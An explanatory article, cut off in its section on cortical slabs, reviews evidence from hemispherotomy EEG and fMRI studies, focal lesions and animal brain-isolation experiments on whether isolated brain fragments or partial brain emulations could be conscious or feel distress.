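# Could isolated brain fragments in partial emulations feel distress?

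## What a brain fragment is and why its state matters

A partial brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces one piece of a nervous system, such as a patch of visual cortex or a single hemisphere, by simulating its neurons and connections. The wider field, whole-brain emulation, aims to run a copy of an entire brain in software. In a living animal, each piece of the brain continuously receives signals from the senses, the body and other brain areas, and sends signals back. A fragment is a piece without these usual inputs and outputs, whether it is living tissue or software. Surgeons create living fragments when they disconnect diseased cortex to stop epileptic seizures. Modellers create simulated ones whenever they model a brain area without the rest of the brain.

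A fragment can feel distress only if it has experiences and some of them feel bad, as pain, fear and misery do. Nobody can ask a fragment how it feels, and most fragments have no way to show it, so the evidence is indirect. Much of it concerns how the fragment's neurons fire. Cortex without its normal inputs may keep firing as awake cortex does, or it may fall into the rhythm of deep sleep, from which people often wake with nothing to report.

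### Why parts come before wholes

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those results, at some chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would probably invent one, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The distinction matters for fragments because a patch of cortex has no behaviour to judge it by, so any reason to suspect experience in its software copy would be that the copy has the same inner workings.

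Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, describe the most foreseeable route to such a copy. A laboratory images preserved brain tissue in enough detail to show single cells and synapses, and software traces the neurons through the images and rebuilds them in three dimensions. The images show only structure, so modellers still have to work out how strongly each synapse acts and how readily each cell fires. They infer this from known links between structure and function or from further scans, then tune the model until it performs as the tissue does.

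No one has completed this for a mammalian brain. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Current projects aim to reconstruct ten cubic millimetres, or two to three per cent of the mouse brain. Models exist of the entire fruit fly brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, but mouse models still cover only a circuit or a region. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human brain emulation a few decades away.

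Researchers also need to emulate parts of brains to test the method, because nobody knows how much biological detail an emulation requires. Sandberg and Bostrom propose to find out by emulating small systems at several levels of detail and comparing each version with the original. Their roadmap lists "partial emulations" as a milestone before the first emulation of a whole animal. Its examples are the retina, invertebrate ganglia and a circuit from the primary visual cortex.

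Their criteria count a "functional brain emulation" as successful if it produces basic activity typical of the species, and their two examples are a slow-wave-sleep state and an awake state. Either would show that the model works, but the difference between them matters greatly to whether the model could feel anything. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* reports a related worry from Sandberg, that flawed early scans might yield brain-damaged emulations that people would have a duty to care for. A partial emulation lacks most of the brain by design. Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) treats the moral status even of emulated animals as uncertain. The bioethics site BioEdge quotes his precaution, which is to assume that an emulation could have the original's mental properties.

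### Four kinds of fragment

Zanichelli and colleagues grade models by size, from a small circuit, through a whole brain area or several interacting areas, to roughly the whole brain, which they define as at least 90 per cent of its neurons. But size is a poor guide to what a model lacks. The locus coeruleus, a brainstem nucleus that helps to keep the cortex awake, has only a few thousand of the about 70 million neurons in a mouse's brain. A model could include 90 per cent of the neurons without containing any of the cells on which wakefulness depends. For questions about experience, it is more useful to sort fragments by their missing parts as well as their size.

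| Fragment | What it contains | What it lacks | Nearest living case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small cortical circuit | Thousands to a few hundred thousand neurons, often a column through all layers of the cortex | Nearly all long-range connections; everything below the cortex | A slice or small slab of cortex in a laboratory |
| Cortical region | One or more whole areas; millions of neurons even in a rodent | The other areas; everything below the cortex | A lobe that surgeons have disconnected |
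| Hemisphere without its arousal system | The cortical areas of one side and the connections between them | The brainstem, the other hemisphere, the senses and the body | A hemisphere that surgeons have disconnected and left in the skull (hemispherotomy) |
| Brainstem without cortex | Circuits for breathing, reflexes and basic reactions; many of the cells that keep a brain awake | The cortex | A child who lost most of the cerebral hemispheres before birth (hydranencephaly) |

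Small brain circuits and regions already exist in software. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an Allen Institute model of mouse visual cortex with about 52,000 detailed neurons, surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones to avoid artefacts at the boundary, and a Blue Brain Project model of rat cortex with 4.2 million neurons. Both teams inferred much of the wiring from statistics instead of tracing it, so under a strict definition these are simulations rather than emulations. Nobody has yet built a hemisphere or a mammalian brainstem from traced wiring. But a brainstem fragment is less remote than that suggests, because researchers have reconstructed brainstem from the larval zebrafish at synaptic resolution, and models constrained by zebrafish wiring already predict the activity of circuits that control the eyes.

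### Activity, experience and unpleasantness

A fragment is in distress only if it is active in a way that could support experience, it has an experience, and that experience is unpleasant. Each condition is necessary for the next but does not guarantee it, so a fragment with suitable activity may still have no experience, and one that has an experience may not be in distress.

Instruments can measure activity but not experience directly. Researchers treat certain patterns of activity as signs of consciousness because they correlate with what intact people report. A few thousand simulated neurons might show the same patterns but lack whatever else experience needs. Inferring that experience is absent is also unsafe, because people sometimes have experiences in deep sleep, when the usual signs point to unconsciousness.

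A fragment might have experiences without having unpleasant ones. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) uses "sentience" for the capacity to have conscious experiences that feel good or bad, which is narrower than consciousness. An isolated patch of visual cortex, if it supported any experience, might support only an impression of colour or movement that felt neither good nor bad. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) applies a stricter test from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, under which a conscious system suffers only if it can also produce negatively valenced states and has a "transparent" model of itself, meaning roughly that the system cannot recognise the model as a model. Distress in the broad sense does not require a self-model, so an ache would count even if it belonged to no one in particular. The broad sense is probably better for fragments, because a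 sense of self is plausibly one of the first things lost when most of the brain is missing, and a definition should not rule out pain for that reason alone.

The idea that software could be conscious is an assumption. Sandberg and Bostrom state it explicitly, as the claim that the same mental state can occur in different physical systems, and Linssen and Koene include it in an axiom that whole-brain emulation is feasible. If the assumption is false, simulated fragments feel nothing in any state, and only living fragments might feel distress.

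### What keeps a cortex awake

The cortex depends on the arousal system to stay awake. This system consists of groups of cells in the brainstem, hypothalamus, basal forebrain and thalamus, which send fibres to almost every part of the cortex and release noradrenaline, acetylcholine, histamine and other transmitters. These chemicals keep cortical neurons close to the voltage at which they fire, partly by closing channels through which potassium leaks out of the cell, but they carry no sensory information. Neurons in this condition respond to small inputs, and the cortex as a whole enters a wake-like state, in which cells fire continuously and irregularly, with little synchrony.

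When a person falls asleep, most of the arousal cells fire less. The electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of brain activity through electrodes on the scalp, then passes through the three stages of non-REM sleep, the kind without rapid eye movements:

- N1 is the passage from waking into sleep. It usually lasts a few minutes, the rhythms of relaxed wakefulness give way to slower and smaller waves, and a faint noise is enough to wake the sleeper.
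- N2 takes up about half of an adult's night. Its marks are spindles, which are short bursts of waves at roughly 11 to 16 Hz, and K-complexes, which are large single waves.
- N3 is deep sleep. Sleep laboratories score it when slow waves occupy at least a fifth of a 30-second stretch of recording.

A slow wave is a large oscillation below about 2 Hz, typically near one per second, produced by neurons that alternate together between firing and silence. When levels of arousal chemicals are low, potassium leaves the neurons more easily, and after a bout of firing this outflow pulls them away from the voltage at which they fire. Large groups then go silent together for an OFF-period, often lasting a few tenths of a second. During deep sleep, a signal from another area may still set off a brief local response, but an OFF-period soon ends it before it can spread and return. Two areas can therefore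 be unable to sustain an exchange even when the wiring between them is intact. Many researchers think consciousness depends on such exchange, which is why the difference between slow waves and wake-like firing matters so much in arguments about fragments.

A living hemisphere without its arousal system has lost the chemical push towards wakefulness. *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) reports slow waves in surgically disconnected cortex while the patients were awake. In a brainstem without cortex, the arousal cells may work normally but have little to arouse. Software doesn't automatically follow either pattern. Most brain models omit the arousal chemicals, as Zanichelli and colleagues note, and modellers often replace the missing connections with background drive, an artificial input that keeps the neurons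 firing. Whether such a model produces OFF-periods depends on the parameter values its builders chose, so a copy of disconnected cortex may not be in the sleep-like state seen in living tissue.

### Islands of awareness

In *Are There Islands of Awareness?*, Bayne, Seth and Massimini (2020) call a conscious fragment an "island of awareness". They define this as a conscious stream or system whose contents are not shaped by sensory input from the world or the body, and which cannot express itself through movement. Their candidates include whole brains outside the skull and hemispheres disconnected by hemispherotomy.

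The definition of an island excludes three conditions that may seem to fit it. In locked-in syndrome, damage to the brainstem cuts nearly all the fibres that control movement, usually sparing vertical eye movements and blinking. Even patients who lose those movements can still hear and feel, so they have lost only output. Dreaming reduces both input and output, but it does so through a temporary change in brain chemistry, and the dreamer can wake and describe the dream. Patients with covert consciousness seem unresponsive but change their brain activity when told to, so they must be able to take in the instruction. Bayne and colleagues estimate that roughly 15 per cent of patients in a vegetative state are covertly conscious. An island cannot receive instructions, and it never wakes to report any experience.

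Some cases come close. The worst forms of Guillain–Barré syndrome, an inflammation of the nerves, can cause total paralysis and block much of sensation, yet a few patients later recall being vividly conscious throughout. The anaesthetic ketamine can block awareness of the body and surroundings while leaving vivid, sometimes terrifying experiences. These cases make it hard to argue that experience, or even fear, needs current input. They lend less support to the idea that a brain fragment could be conscious, because each person's brain is whole and has had a lifetime of ordinary contact with the world.

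A simulated fragment that receives only background drive would, if conscious, be an island of awareness. A model of visual cortex that receives films through a simulated thalamus would fall just outside the definition, since the film could shape what it experiences. Researchers can read every neuron in either model at any moment, which no surgeon can do with a patient. That access may be of limited help, because Bayne and colleagues doubt that the links between neural activity and the content of experience found in ordinary brains hold in unusual ones.

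### A missing switch or a missing component

The arousal system may be part of consciousness, or it may only turn consciousness on. Bayne and colleagues explain the difference with a forest fire. Lightning can start one, but a burning cigarette can start the same fire. If the arousal system is an enabling factor in this causal sense, something else could do its job, such as electrical or chemical stimulation, and the cortex alone might then suffice for experience. An enabling factor in the constitutive sense is more like the wood, which is part of what burns. If arousal activity is constitutive, a disconnected hemisphere cannot be conscious no matter how it is stimulated, although a whole brain outside the body still could be. Bayne and colleagues also allow for a mixture, in which the brainstem and midline thalamus are causal while other parts of the thalamus, which connect distant areas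 of cortex, are constitutive.

The difference matters in software because background drive is easy to add, and modellers add it for reasons unrelated to consciousness. If the arousal system is only a switch, they could unintentionally turn on an experience in a simulated hemisphere. If it is a component, no amount of drive can replace it, because a noisy current that raises the firing rate does not reproduce the cells the model leaves out. The same reasoning applies beyond the brain. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) holds that a simulation must include a virtual or physical body, an environment and control loops if these belong to the organisation that constitutes consciousness.

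Modellers can also simulate the missing component, but that produces a larger fragment, and they have to ask again what it lacks. The argument also doesn't imply that a brainstem without a cortex is conscious, because a brainstem could be necessary for consciousness without being enough for it.

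## Cortex cut off by epilepsy surgery

Hemispherotomy is surgery that disconnects all or a large part of a damaged hemisphere to treat seizures that start there and do not respond to drugs. Many of the patients are children. The healthy hemisphere still supports an ordinary waking life, and anything the patient reports comes from that side, so researchers have had to judge the state of the isolated side from its electrical activity and blood flow.

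### What the operation cuts

Surgeons once removed the diseased hemisphere, but they now prefer to disconnect it because this causes fewer complications. *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* (Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues, 2020) describes one version of the operation. The surgeon enters between the hemispheres and cuts the corpus callosum, the main connection between them. This gives access to the fluid-filled ventricles, from which the surgeon cuts the white matter around the thalamus. The cut severs the internal capsule, which carries fibres between the cortex and the thalamus, brainstem and spinal cord, along with two smaller tracts, the fornix and the anterior commissure. It spares the long bundles that join the frontal, temporal, parietal and occipital areas within the hemisphere.

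The isolated cortex therefore keeps much of its internal wiring, apart from any damaged tissue the surgeon removes. It also keeps its blood supply, which delivers oxygen and nutrients but does not replace the arousal chemicals that the severed fibres used to release. In some patients, fibres from the olfactory bulb survive as well. A hemisphere that still receives smell signals falls just outside the definition of an island of awareness. Colombo and colleagues suggest testing whether the isolated cortex of such patients can tell familiar odours from unfamiliar ones.

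Unlike brain tissue grown in a laboratory, this cortex developed inside a person with a body and senses. A partial emulation traced from an adult brain would have a similar history, because the scanned synapses would have formed during an ordinary life. However, the patients' tissue is a poor match for an emulation of a healthy brain, because surgeons only disconnect hemispheres that are unhealthy.

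### Ten children before and after surgery

Until recently, studies that compared the background EEG of the two sides after hemispherotomy used patients under general anaesthesia, which itself slows the EEG. To study awake patients, Colombo and colleagues searched the files of an epilepsy surgery centre in Milan and found ten children with a waking EEG from the year before surgery and another from at least six months after it. Seven of the children had an entire hemisphere disconnected, and three had only the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes on one side disconnected. The epilepsy came from a lack of oxygen or blood around birth in six children and from malformed cortex in four. The children were between 2 and 11 years old at the first recording, and the second took place 7 to 35 months after surgery, about 20 months on average.

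During the recordings, the children lay on a bed or in a parent's arms and alternately opened and closed their eyes. Some of the younger ones watched cartoons to keep them still. A neurologist removed every stretch that contained epileptic discharges or movement artefacts, which left an average of about seven minutes per recording. The researchers then measured the power of waves between 0.5 and 2 Hz. They also measured the spectral exponent, and based most of their argument on it.

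An EEG contains waves of many frequencies at once, and the slow ones almost always carry more power than the fast ones. The spectral exponent expresses how steeply power falls as frequency rises. To calculate it, the researchers divided each recording into overlapping three-second windows, worked out the power at every frequency in each window, and averaged the results. They plotted power against frequency with both axes logarithmic, which makes the curve close to a straight line:

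log P(f) = a + b · log f

Here P(f) is the power at frequency f, a is the overall height of the line, and the slope b is the spectral exponent. With an exponent of −2, doubling the frequency cuts the power to a quarter, and with −3, to an eighth. Regular rhythms produce bumps that would distort the slope, so the researchers fitted a preliminary line, discarded the frequencies that rose well above it, and fitted the line again. They used frequencies from 0.5 to 20 Hz because muscle activity contaminates higher frequencies in children. They then took the median over all pairs of neighbouring electrodes above the isolated cortex, and did the same for the matching area on the other side.

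In earlier studies, exponents were more negative when people were unconscious in sleep, under anaesthesia or after brain injury. The measure also correctly identified people who were conscious but could not respond, such as those dreaming under ketamine and patients with locked-in syndrome. It suits damaged brains because missing tissue can weaken the whole signal, which lowers the line without necessarily changing its slope.

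The team compared the children with 44 others, aged 2 to 16, who had no neurological abnormalities and had passed through all three stages of non-REM sleep during a daytime nap. A different filter had removed the slowest activity from the nap recordings, so for this comparison the researchers recalculated every exponent from 1 Hz upwards. Where the isolated cortex falls on the scale from waking to deep sleep therefore does not depend on its waves below 1 Hz.

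| Measure | Isolated cortex | Matching cortex on the connected side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow-wave power higher after surgery | 10 of 10 children | 9 of 10 children, but the average rise was not statistically significant |
| Spectral exponent more negative after surgery | 10 of 10 children | 5 of 10 children |
| Nearest reference state before surgery | N1 (passage into sleep) | Waking |
| Nearest reference state after surgery | Between N2 and N3 (deep sleep) | Waking |

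Nine of the ten isolated cortices had exponents outside the waking range of the reference children, and the tenth had an exponent below all but one of the waking values. All ten had lower exponents than children of the same age had when awake or in N1 sleep. In one 11-year-old girl, who had had a stroke around birth, waves larger than 50 microvolts appeared over the left hemisphere while she was awake, a year after surgery.

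The isolated cortex's activity differed from ordinary sleep, however. It produced no spindles, as expected, because spindles come from the thalamus. Its slow waves were smaller and longer-lasting than those of the sleeping children. Colombo and colleagues suggest that, without the thalamus to synchronise them, patches of cortex generate slow waves out of step with each other, so the waves partly cancel at the scalp. If so, some patches would be active while others were silent, unlike in ordinary deep sleep. Nobody knows whether active patches in an isolated hemisphere can exchange signals for long enough to matter for experience, and scalp electrodes could not show this.

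### Which lost connection causes the slowing

Colombo and colleagues conclude that the slow waves are caused mainly by the loss of subcortical input. The operation cuts each hemisphere off from the other, but only the isolated one also loses its subcortical input. If losing the other hemisphere were enough to cause slow waves, they should have appeared on both sides. However, the spectral exponent on the connected side did not change in a consistent direction, and people who have had only the corpus callosum cut do not show the slowing either.

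The comparison has two weaknesses. The healthy hemisphere may have lost little useful input, because its partner was damaged, while the damaged hemisphere lost contact with a healthy one. Slow-wave power also did rise on the connected side in nine children, so the lack of a significant effect may partly reflect the small sample. The evidence from the callosotomy patients makes the conclusion more secure than it would be from the ten children alone.

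Even if the conclusion is right, it leaves open which input matters, because the same cut removes both the fibres that deliver arousal chemicals and the fibres that carry ordinary signals from the thalamus. A modeller can separate the two, for instance by simulating a hemisphere with its thalamus but without arousal chemicals. No hemispherotomy patient is in that condition, so we cannot predict from the Milan recordings how such a model would behave. The recordings support a narrower claim, that human cortex deprived of both kinds of input falls into slow waves and stays there. As far as Colombo and colleagues know, theirs is the first evidence that the pattern lasts for months and years after complete disconnection. If an isolated hemisphere can slowly regain wakefulness, it had not done so in these children after as much as three years.

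### How strongly the EEG points to unconsciousness

The same team drew a firmer conclusion in *Hemispherotomy*, a February 2025 preprint whose subtitle called the isolated cortex "a cortical island of sleep-like activity". They judged the cortex's electrical state "not compatible with the presence of an island of awareness". In the version that *PLOS Biology* published in October, they wrote that the slow waves "provisionally support" the inference that awareness is absent or reduced, although the central results were the same.

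The weaker wording fits the evidence better. Slow waves and steep spectra are good signs of unconsciousness on average, but people woken from deep sleep sometimes report dreams, and people with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, are conscious despite very large slow waves. The evidence for the spectral exponent also comes from brains whose cortex was still connected to the rest, so applying it to an isolated hemisphere is an extrapolation.

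Scalp electrodes could also miss a small region with wake-like firing among large slow waves, because each electrode picks up the summed activity of a wide area. In sleepwalking and related disorders, electrodes inside the brain have found local patches of wake-like activity that the scalp EEG largely missed. The Milan team used only 19 electrodes on each child's head.

The tissue was also abnormal before surgery. Its exponents already lay between those of waking and N1 sleep, perhaps because of malformations, scarring or the epilepsy itself. Each child was compared with their own recordings from before surgery, so disease cannot easily explain the further drop afterwards. But a healthy hemisphere, or a faithful copy of one, could settle in a somewhat different state.

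A more serious limitation is that the researchers examined only a few minutes of quiet activity per child. Without overnight recordings, they could not tell whether the isolated cortex has cycles of its own. They also had to exclude epileptic discharges, which distort the spectrum. But an isolated hemisphere can go on having seizures that do not reach the rest of the brain, and Blauwblomme and colleagues list such continuing seizure activity as one reason for excluding patients from their scans. During a seizure, neurons fire intensely and in step, which differs from both slow waves and waking activity, so the Milan results are not evidence about whether isolated cortex has experiences during seizures.

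None of these measurements indicates whether an experience would be unpleasant. The exponent tracks whether people are likely to be conscious, and in its uses so far, its range of values has been the same in awake people whether they are content or miserable.

### Networks that survive isolation

Brain scans of isolated hemispheres at first seem to support a different conclusion. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which lag behind neural activity by a few seconds. When a person rests in the scanner, signals from certain distant regions rise and fall together, and researchers call such a group of regions a network. The best known is the default-mode network, which becomes more active when people remember, plan or daydream. It includes the precuneus and the medial prefrontal cortex, near the brain's midline, and the angular gyrus, at the side.

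Blauwblomme and colleagues enrolled eight children who had undergone hemispherotomy in Paris, but got usable scans from only two. One had surgery at 14 for brain inflammation and went on to attend an ordinary high school and speak three languages. The other had surgery at 2 for an overgrown hemisphere and was bilingual when he was scanned at 4. In healthy children, the average signals of the two hemispheres correlated at about 0.5 to 0.75, depending on age. In the two patients, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.03, as expected if the surgeons had made all the intended cuts. Blood flow in the affected parts of the isolated hemisphere was a little over a third of the normal value in the older boy and about three quarters in the younger.

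The isolated hemispheres still contained all six networks the team looked for, including the visual, motor and default-mode networks. Athena Demertzi, who co-led the study, told Scientific American that the pattern of activity was not random, although one would expect such a hemisphere to show random activity or none.

The team also tried to estimate a level of consciousness. They trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort cases into groups, on scans of 26 adults in a minimally conscious state and 19 in a vegetative state. Minimally conscious patients show some purposeful behaviour, such as following a command or tracking a moving object with their eyes, while vegetative patients show only reflexes. Only the older boy was similar enough to these adults for the comparison. The classifier gave his connected hemisphere a 0.96 probability of belonging to the minimally conscious group,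 and his isolated one 0.65.

At best, these numbers rank the two hemispheres. The connected one belonged to a fully conscious teenager and scored as minimally conscious only because the classifier had no higher category. Blauwblomme and colleagues describe the isolated hemisphere as closer to the vegetative group, whereas Colombo and colleagues cite it as resembling the minimally conscious one. A probability of 0.65 leans weakly towards minimal consciousness. Neither reading should carry much weight, because the result comes from one patient and the classifier was trained on adults with severe brain damage. The Paris team itself calls the classification only indicative.

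A group in Bonn has since scanned more people and reported, in a 2024 preprint, that all seven of the brain's core networks still seemed active in the isolated hemisphere in patients scanned up to 19 years after surgery. Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026) studied only one of these networks in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*. They compared 26 patients with 24 healthy people. In each hemisphere, they chose a point in the precuneus and calculated how closely its signal followed the signal at every other point in the brain.

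The figure of 26 applies only to the connected hemispheres. The team could analyse just eight isolated hemispheres, because in most patients the original damage had destroyed too much of the default-mode network on that side. In those eight, activity in the precuneus still rose and fell with activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, about as strongly as in healthy people, but showed no significant correlation with activity in the connected hemisphere. Two patients were also scanned before surgery. Both had one network spanning the two hemispheres before the operation and two separate halves afterwards, although one of them had lost the link to the medial prefrontal cortex on the isolated side by five months after surgery.

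In a healthy brain, activity in the default-mode network tends to fall when activity in certain other regions rises. The one change in the isolated hemispheres was that these negative correlations were significantly weaker. Patients with disorders of consciousness and people under anaesthesia lose these correlations. Bauer and colleagues take this as a hint that, if an isolated hemisphere is conscious at all, its level of consciousness is lower than in normal waking.

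Some signal from the healthy hemisphere may have leaked into the isolated one, because two of the main regions lie beside the midline and the analysis blurs the images slightly. Bauer and colleagues say they cannot rule this out. Leakage probably does not explain the whole result, because strong leakage should also have made the isolated precuneus correlate with the healthy side, and that correlation was not significant. But with eight hemispheres, a modest effect could have gone undetected.

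### Why a network is not a sign of awareness

Bauer and colleagues call default-mode activity necessary but not sufficient for consciousness. The claim that it is not sufficient is secure, because researchers have found the same networks in people in coma, under general anaesthesia and in deep sleep. The claim that it is necessary is more doubtful, because psychedelic drugs can disrupt the default-mode network while people have vivid experiences. Neither the presence nor the absence of default-mode activity is therefore strong evidence about whether an isolated hemisphere is conscious.

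The difference in timescale explains how the scan and EEG findings can both be correct. The Paris and Bonn teams filtered their data to keep only fluctuations slower than about 0.1 Hz, which take ten seconds or more. A slow wave takes about one second. Neurons across a hemisphere could fall silent every second or two, too often for any long exchange of signals, while their average activity still rose and fell together over half a minute. The scans would then show an intact network but not the interruptions. Some studies in rodents link slow waves to unusually strong connectivity within the default-mode network, which would make the two findings parts of the same condition.

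Anatomy probably accounts for much of the rest. The operation spares the long bundles inside the hemisphere, and regions that share direct connections tend to fluctuate together whatever state they are in. Blauwblomme and colleagues favour this as a working hypothesis. They also found that signals from blood vessels can look like a neural connection. In the younger boy, the isolated cortex appeared to communicate with the cerebellum, which the surgery should have made impossible. This link disappeared when the team subtracted the signal of a large vein that drains both hemispheres. The networks inside the isolated hemisphere remained after the same correction, so they were not just an effect of circulation.

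Software has no veins, but the point about anatomy still applies to an emulation. A hemisphere emulated from traced connections would very likely show something like a default-mode network, because its builders would have copied the wiring that produces one. Checking for that network would be a reasonable test of whether they had copied the wiring correctly, but finding it would be poor evidence that the model was aware of anything.

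All three teams recommend the same next step, which is to stimulate the isolated cortex and measure how complex its response is.

### Slow waves around small wounds

Cortex can produce slow waves after losing only some of its connections. Russo, Pigorini and colleagues (2021), in *Focal lesions induce large-scale percolation of sleep-like intracerebral activity in awake humans*, studied 21 people with epilepsy who had electrodes implanted in their brains to locate the source of their seizures. At the end of such an investigation, doctors can burn away a little of the suspect tissue, without anaesthetic, by passing a current between two neighbouring electrode contacts. Each burn is an ellipsoid about 6 millimetres long and 3 millimetres wide. The team compared around 12 minutes of waking activity before the burns with a similar period afterwards. For 19 of the patients, they also had recordings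 of deep sleep from the same electrodes.

After the burns, slow waves appeared in brains that were otherwise awake, and they matched those each person had produced during sleep. Most were within about 3 centimetres of the damage, but some appeared as far as 6 centimetres away, in areas connected to the burned sites. Before making the burns, the researchers had sent single electrical pulses from the chosen sites and noted which areas responded. These responses predicted where the slow waves would later appear.

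The experiment provides two things the hemispherotomy data lacked, recordings from inside the brain and a comparison of each person's waking slow waves with that person's own sleep. It also complicates the account of what causes the waves. These patients' arousal systems were working, and the waves spread along connections between cortical areas, which suggests that losing cortical input can contribute. Timing may explain part of the difference, since Russo and colleagues recorded soon after the injury, with the electrodes still in place, whereas the Milan children had months to adapt to the loss of the opposite hemisphere. Burning also injures tissue directly, so the waves near the wound may not be due to disconnection alone.

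The result suggests that a brain fragment may not be "asleep" or "awake" as a whole. A person can be alert while a few centimetres of their cortex produce sleep-like waves. A large simulated region that lacks only some of its inputs might likewise have slow waves near the missing connections and wake-like activity further in.

### An isolated piece of frontal lobe

Colombo and colleagues cite a 2025 case report by Joshi and colleagues that describes a more extreme state in a smaller fragment, part of one frontal lobe that surgeons had isolated. Slow waves dominated the patient's EEG, but electrodes inside the brain also picked up burst suppression in one area, a pattern in which the recording stays almost flat for seconds or even minutes between short bursts of large waves. Doctors see this pattern in the deepest anaesthesia and in profound coma. In 1952, Henry and Scoville described a similar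 pattern in isolated human cortex, from recordings made during lobotomies.

One patient cannot show how common this is, or whether the piece's size, position or disease was responsible. Scalp recordings can hide patches of wakefulness, as in sleepwalkers, and this case shows that they can also make a nearly silent piece of cortex look as if it were in deep sleep. In animals, smaller pieces of isolated cortex have longer silent periods, which would fit the difference between a patch of frontal lobe and a whole hemisphere.

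Steriade (1994) attributed full burst suppression to an almost complete disconnection within the circuits that generate the EEG. His evidence was that volleys of input to the thalamus and cortex restored normal activity in single cells and in the EEG. The silent neurons could still function and lacked only input to activate them. Such volleys cannot reach a piece of frontal lobe that a surgeon has disconnected from the circuit, but a simulated piece of the same size receives background drive for as long as the program runs.

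## Isolated brain tissue in the laboratory

Hemispherotomy cuts the cortex off from arousal chemicals, the thalamus and the opposite hemisphere in a single operation. In animal experiments, physiologists can remove these inputs separately. They can also choose how much cortex to isolate and, in a dish, change the fluid around it.

### Cats with a divided brainstem

The Belgian physiologist Frédéric Bremer introduced two such preparations in cats in 1935. In the first, the *encéphale isolé* or isolated brain, he cut between the brainstem and the spinal cord. This paralysed the body and blocked pain signals from it, but left the nerves of the head connected to the brain. According to *Frederic Bremer, 1892-1982* (Jasper, 1982), the eyes and the EEG still showed the usual signs of sleeping and waking. In the second, the *cerveau isolé* or isolated forebrain, Bremer cut higher up, through the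 midbrain. The cat then seemed permanently asleep or in a coma, although signals from the eyes and nose could still reach the cortex.

Bremer thought the higher cut deprived the cortex of sensory input. *Neurophysiology of the States of Sleep* quotes his view that waking depends on a "steady flow of excitatory impulses" to the cortex. *A Century Searching for the Neurons Necessary for Wakefulness* (Grady, Boes and Geerling, 2022) describes later experiments that traced the coma to the loss of a small amount of tissue in the upper brainstem instead. Cuts just in front of the trigeminal nerve, which carries sensation from the face, caused coma, and cuts just behind it did not, so sensation from the face seemed to keep the cats awake. But another team cut at an angle that separated the nerve from the forebrain and spared more of the upper brainstem. Those cats fell into a coma only after a second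 cut further forward.

Stimulation experiments also suggested that wakefulness depends on the brainstem. *Finding synchrony in the desynchronized EEG* recounts how Giuseppe Moruzzi and Horace Magoun passed current through the core of the brainstem in anaesthetised cats. Fast activity replaced slow waves in every cortical region, and after strong stimulation the change outlasted the current. A simulated visual cortex that receives films therefore lacks the brainstem input that these experiments found to matter for wakefulness.

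Other teams removed the thalamus and left the arousal cells of the brainstem in place. Grady and colleagues describe cats that were awake and moving within one to three days of losing the entire thalamus except for the part that relays visual signals. Rats with nearly complete thalamic damage spent normal amounts of time asleep and awake, and their EEG was largely normal apart from the missing spindles. So losing thalamic input and losing brainstem input, which happen together in a disconnected human hemisphere, have different effects. A cortex can be awake without most of its thalamus, but a forebrain that has just lost its brainstem looks asleep even with the thalamus attached.

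An observer relying only on an EEG can also underestimate how awake an animal is. The cats without a thalamus were moving about by the third day at the latest, but their EEG did not return to a normal waking pattern until the tenth day. For most fragments, electrical activity is the only evidence an observer has.

### Forebrains that woke up again

The sleep-like state after Bremer's higher cut is not always permanent. Grady and colleagues report that some animals regained faster cortical activity and a daily rhythm over the following month. Villablanca cut through the midbrain of kittens 9 to 27 days old and kept them alive for up to 135 days (*Sleep-waking states develop independently in the isolated forebrain and brain stem*, 2001). After about day 40, the isolated forebrain alternated between sleeping and waking rhythms like those of intact adult cats. Smells generally changed its activity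 from sleeping to waking. The brainstem behind the cut had its own cycle, which was usually not synchronized with the forebrain's.

Not every laboratory saw this. *Telencephalic and rhombencephalic sleep in the cat* reports that in cats that survived long after such cuts, the forebrain produced a continuous mixture of spindles and slow waves, whether the rest of the animal was awake or asleep. Differences in age, survival time or the level of the cut might explain the disagreement.

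Recovery is plausible because the midbrain cut leaves the hypothalamus and basal forebrain attached to the cortex, and both contain arousal cells. Grady and colleagues note that electrically stimulating the basal forebrain can produce waking activity in cats with Bremer's higher cut. A disconnected human hemisphere has lost most of its links to these cells, which may be why the children in Milan showed no comparable recovery. An emulation of a forebrain with its hypothalamus might therefore wake up where an emulation of the cortex alone would not.

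Villablanca concluded that the forebrain can support wakefulness by itself and, "hypothetically, perhaps even awareness". His evidence for wakefulness is stronger than an EEG alone because, in cats whose cut lay behind the nerve cells that control most eye movements, the eyes and pupils behaved as they normally do in each state of sleep or wakefulness. These forebrains could smell and could move the eyes, so they were not islands of awareness. But neither the EEG rhythms nor the eye movements show that the forebrain experienced anything.

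### Why the size of the piece matters

For smaller fragments, the best evidence comes from slabs of cortex that a group at Laval University in Quebec isolated inside the brains of anaesthetised cats. In 29 cats, the researchers slid a curved knife beneath the surface of the cortex and cut free a slab about 10 mm long and 6 mm wide, which they left in place with its covering membrane almost intact. In six other cats, they isolated an entire fold of cortex, or gyrus, about 30 by 20 mm.

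The small slabs were silent most of the time. In 23 of the 29 cats, they produced spontaneous bursts of activity two to six times a minute. Each burst lasted between half a second and three seconds, and the silences between them lasted up to a minute. The slabs in the other six cats never fired spontaneously, although a weak electrical pulse could trigger a burst in four of them. The isolated gyri, by contrast, produced a slow oscillation at roughly the same rate as connected cortex.

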